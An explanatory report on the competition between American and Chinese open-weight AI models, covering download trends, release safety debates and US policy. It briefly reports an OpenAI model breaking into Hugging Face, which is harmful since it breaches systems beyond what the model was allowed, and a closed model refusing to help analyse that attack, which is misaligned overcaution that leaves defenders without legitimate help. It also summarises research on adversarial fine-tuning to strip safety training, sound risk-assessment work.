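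Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, and by March it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though people may still have been using Llama a little, because the data cover only the ten most used open models each month.

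Lambert and Brand think that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people tend to pick the best open model available. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a partial exception, because it was never the strongest open model but was downloaded extremely often for its size. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same number of days after release. The larger gpt-oss had about 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed behind the tenth-placed model in its own class.

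By May 2026 the larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads and the smaller one had 68.3 million. Comparing the larger model with others of similar size probably overstates its standing somewhat, because its nearest rival by downloads was a Mistral model from April 2024 and the Chinese flagships are mostly in a bigger size class. Both totals are still strong for models that OpenAI had not replaced.

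Downloads are a poor measure of use, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees may register as one download. Hugging Face also misses use of the copies that cloud companies keep and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. These problems make the exact totals unreliable, and they probably exaggerate the lead of Qwen, whose small models account for much of its count. But they can't easily explain why fine-tuned versions and OpenRouter traffic also shifted toward Chinese models.

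### The ATOM Project

Lambert had already argued for an American response in *Towards American Truly Open Models* (ATOM), published in Interconnects on August 4, 2025, the day before gpt-oss came out. He pointed out that Chinese organisations had made all ten of the top open models on Arena (then called LMArena). At least five Chinese labs were publishing models that matched or beat the best American one, while the United States depended mainly on Meta. Lambert compared this to racing one runner against a team of five and complaining when he didn't win every time.

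Lambert's main recommendation was that the United States should maintain at least one lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. Beyond that minimum, the essay calls for several clusters of that size at different centres, so that the effort could survive one failed project and the teams could learn from each other. Lambert warned against spreading the chips across many small projects, because none would have enough to train a leading model. He wanted results within 6 to 12 months, with money from companies, philanthropists and government.

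These labs would publish models at the frontier as well as smaller ones, down to some that run on a phone. Ideally they would release the training data and code too. Lambert gave several reasons:

- **Research.** Academics need models they can take apart. Much of the work on a popular new training method was using Qwen, because it was the best model available for the purpose.
- **Long-term progress.** Closed labs spend most of their effort on their next model, whereas outside researchers can pursue ideas that may take ten years to pay off.
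- **Business.** Companies can adapt an open model cheaply and keep their data away from a few large providers.
- **Security and influence.** American users worry about hidden flaws and censorship in Chinese models, and a country whose models become the default gains influence abroad.

The research argument is the most convincing, since closed models can't do this job. The security argument is weaker as a case for the whole programme, because a business that distrusts Chinese models can buy a closed American one unless it needs to run the model itself. Lambert said the project was not a fundraising effort, but he has worked on AI2's Olmo models, and AI2 would be an obvious candidate for the money.

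By the end of 2026 the United States had much of the computing power he asked for. Meta and Amazon each have far more than 10,000 leading chips. Both have released the weights of large models but not the training data, so researchers still lack a leading American model they can study in full.

### How much Chinese competition explains

Some companies have said that China influenced them. Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history came soon after DeepSeek-R1, and Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay named American leadership in open models as a goal. Reflection raised its money by promising to rival the Chinese labs. But Amazon didn't mention China when it explained why it released Ergo.

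The rest is inference from timing. OpenAI published gpt-oss within days of China taking the lead in downloads, and Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on August 10, 2026, less than four weeks after Kimi K3 launched. The timing is limited evidence, because Meta had already said in April, three months before K3 came out, that it hoped to open later Muse models.

There is still good reason to expect competition to have some effect. If a free Chinese model is already as good as a lab's older model, many of the customers who might pay for the older model can use the Chinese one instead, so the lab loses less revenue by publishing its own. This gives labs a reason to release models that roughly match the Chinese ones, but not better ones. Not everyone in the industry welcomes the competition. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that a world dominated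 by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", as quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### Will the gap close?

In October 2026, after Meta released Muse Spark Open and Reflection announced Beam, Lambert judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had been "reduced roughly by half" in many ways. He placed Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released in June, but behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. In his view, American open models had gone from largely irrelevant to people who need top performance to "behind but relevant". Kimi K3.1 Pro then raised the standard for Chinese open models in November, and Ergo raised it for American ones in December. By Raschka's figures, the two were about three months apart.

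Lambert does not expect open models to catch up fully with closed ones. In February 2026 he thought the most likely outcome by far was a continuing lag of six to nine months. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argued that each generation of models needs more investment, which only revenue will attract in the long run. A company that gives its model away earns less from it, so eventually it can't afford to keep up. He expected Chinese labs to run into funding trouble first, perhaps by late 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. Closed labs also learn from how millions of people use their coding agents, while the maker of a downloaded model sees little of its use.

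Closed labs have not yet pulled further ahead, which Lambert himself finds surprising given how much more computing power they have. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models are catching up faster with each major advance. Open models took eight and a half months to match the first closed reasoning model, but less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the study treats as the start of the era of AI agents. Makers of open models are also finding ways to charge for them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models whose licences set a revenue limit like Muse Spark Open's.

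The funding argument applies best to companies like Moonshot and Reflection, which have no other large business to pay for training. Amazon and Meta can pay for training out of other revenue. Lambert expects the United States to slowly regain ground in the use of open models starting in early 2027. How much it regains will depend partly on which models these companies keep closed. Meta, for example, has kept Muse Wonder closed, a model Lambert considers about as good as GPT-6 Astra.

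## How safety concerns and government policy affect release

Publishing weights creates safety problems that selling access doesn't. A lab can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and it can't monitor users or cut off someone who asks for help with a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments and developers handle open-weight models, finds that they share no standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish, so each lab decides for itself.

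### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For example, if a model explains how to grow a bacterium but a textbook does so just as well, the marginal risk is small. They found that existing research was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk of open models.

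In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could do with an altered copy of gpt-oss. Other developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about altered copies. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

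OpenAI tested whether this attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level of danger the company calls High. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already rated o3, a closed model, below High. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by only one point. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss stayed below High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

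The comparison with other open models was closer. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of them at biology, and on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. But on most tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what attackers could do in biology. Even this small increase may be an overestimate, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same harmful training. However, a real attacker with better data and tools might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

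Marginal risk can change within weeks. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to test them, so the comparison was already out of date when OpenAI published it. Each strong open model raises the baseline for the next one, so a model that would have added a lot of danger in January may add almost none in July, even though it is just as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level. They recommended that labs consider absolute risk too.

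Meta made a similar comparison a year later. Its model card for Muse Glimmer, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B* by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, compares the model with Kimi K3 on six biology and chemistry tests. Glimmer scored lower on all six, including a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where it scored 37% and K3 scored 48%. Meta cited Glimmer's weakness relative to larger open models as a sign that releasing it was unlikely to enable new threats. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had published K3's weights two weeks earlier. So a strong open Chinese model gives an American lab a safety argument for releasing its own, in addition to the commercial one.

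### Meta's thresholds for Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a much larger model, and Glimmer's argument wouldn't work as well for it. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that it met the thresholds for release in the company's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which appears to be an earlier version, sorts models into three levels:

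- *Moderate or lower*: the model couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a small group of unskilled people making a known biological weapon. Meta can release it.
- *High*: releasing the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.
- *Critical*: merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta tightens access to the weights and continues only if safeguards bring the risk down.

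Meta counts an outcome as a new danger only if people couldn't achieve it without general-purpose AI, so another company's dangerous open model shouldn't make Meta's own more acceptable. This is a sensible guard against the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues feared.

Users can remove Muse Spark Open's extra safety training, which matters little if the model was already at the moderate risk level without it, but a great deal if the training brought it down from High. Meta didn't say which was the case in its announcement, and promised a full evaluation report later. Biology is the most likely problem. In Glimmer's model card, Meta noted that the original Muse Spark had rated moderate or lower for hacking and for loss of control, but it did not say the same for biology, the risk Wang had stressed in June.

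The extra work may explain some of Meta's delay. Muse Spark 1.2 launched five days before Meta promised to release its weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). So if Muse Spark Open is that version, users waited 71 days for the weights.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, as the US government considered restricting Chinese open models, the companies argued publicly about these risks. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first 25 signers included Meta and Microsoft. The list grew to 235 signers, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei published his reply for Anthropic on July 27.

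The signers conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, above all in biology, where defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid vaccines.

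An incident that month supports the signers' view on hacking. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model mistook the request for a hacking attempt and refused, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own servers. A closed lab could avoid this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but the defenders would then depend on the lab's approval during an emergency. Software makers can also often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. The signers seem right about much of cybersecurity, and Amodei about biology. If so, a lab should be more willing to publish a model that is good at coding than one that is equally good at virology.

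The disagreement about safeguards is partly about two different tasks, discovering safeguards and keeping them in place. The signers made a good argument about discovery, that openness lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop protections, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Amodei was talking about keeping safeguards in place when he said guardrails are very hard to apply to open models. But he also mentioned promising research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer.

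The two sides partly agree about distillation. The signers defended it as a widely used technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Amodei also supported targeted measures, but he considers large-scale distillation a much bigger threat than they do, because it can bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones despite their shortage of chips. The two sides would probably disagree about what counts as unlawful copying. Closed labs' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, so if breaking those terms counts, the labs can largely decide what is unlawful.

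They differ most over the burden of proof. The signers wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model before release. Amodei has the better argument here, because a lab can't take back released weights once harm has been demonstrated. But his rule would be harder for open models to meet, since a closed model could pass with the help of monitoring and account bans, while an open model of the same ability would have to be safe without them. Labs would probably publish fewer of their strongest models as a result, though Anthropic would lose nothing because it publishes none.

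Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was among the first signers, makes the case in terms of the national interest. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance in it. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could and open-source AI to spread freely. Qwen's popularity is good evidence that developers will build on Chinese models if those are the best free ones. But open American weights also help China. Kitson reports that Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that. Someone mainly worried about Chinese power could reasonably prefer closed American models.

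Andreessen Horowitz also has money at stake, because it has invested in Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Replit and Arena, which all signed the letter. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish their own models. Replit builds its product on other companies' models, so it saves money when good ones are free. Andreessen Horowitz has also bought shares in OpenAI, so its investments are not all on one side.

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence about its release plans, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol.

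### US policy up to the AI Action Plan

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, against Meta's terms. This made open release politically riskier for Meta, which responded within days by offering Llama to US defence agencies.

Regulators had so far left labs free to publish model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models for dangerous capabilities but not to restrict them yet. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse, in some cases including misuse of copies that others had altered. The bill would have given Meta a legal reason to keep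 its largest models closed.

The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and argues that such models could become global standards in business and research. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer. To support open models, the administration proposed to:

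- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can get it without long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, then a pilot project, and make that resource permanent;
- help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The clearest results are in research. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to AI2 for open models for science, and the foundation then began looking for an organisation to run the permanent research resource. CAISI has also tested Chinese models, which a separate chapter of the plan had recommended. But the signers of the July 2026 letter still asked the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers.

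The plan has brought AI2 money to build open models. It does much less for frontier labs, because it neither pays for their releases nor protects them from lawsuits over misuse. Its main benefit to them is making a ban on American open models less likely, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a business around such models.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Officials had already considered restricting Chinese open models in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked every proposal. The idea returned after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Across the two years, the options included:

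- putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence;
- imposing sanctions, or banning US cloud companies from doing business with the labs;
- letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- issuing an official warning to discourage companies from using them.

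The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, describes weeks of debate among the president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries. After an industry outcry, they set the bans aside for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Amodei had already denied that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open models, and had written that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about bad actors. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness. Brockman told Axios that he had taken no part in talks with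 the administration about a ban (*White House draws new AI line on China*).

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that both companies have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. Sanctions for distillation could hurt Moonshot as much as a ban on its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions in July, while the White House kept praising open models in general. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denies. The accusation is doubtful because Fable 5 came out little more than a month before K3.

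A ban on Chinese models would give American labs reasons both to release open models and to withhold them. Companies that run Qwen or Kimi on their own servers would need a replacement, so an American open model would attract more users. But without a free Chinese alternative, more customers would pay for a closed lab's older models, so the lab would lose more revenue by releasing their weights. Amazon and Nvidia, which profit when people run open models, would probably publish more, while OpenAI and Google might publish less.

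In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before launch. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the text, which explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. This makes openness slightly more attractive, since labs need not fear that the framework will later be used against a model they have published. The benefit is small for a company like Meta that sells a closed version first, because the government may already have reviewed that version before the open release. Officials also have a reason to press for changes before an open release, because they can't force a model offline once its weights are published. In June they forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose weights were not published, offline for nearly three weeks.

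The government has gone further in restricting its own use of Chinese models. On October 19, the Department of Homeland Security published an order from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying the technology the order covers. The order does not affect private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

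The government could extend this approach by barring its contractors from using Chinese models in federal work. Such a rule would probably encourage American releases more than a general ban would. Contractors that need to run models on their own machines would have to choose American or allied ones for that work. Everyone else could still use Chinese models, so American labs would have to keep their own competitive. Meta could profit directly, because many large contractors earn more than $20 million a month and would have to negotiate terms with it to use Muse Spark Open.
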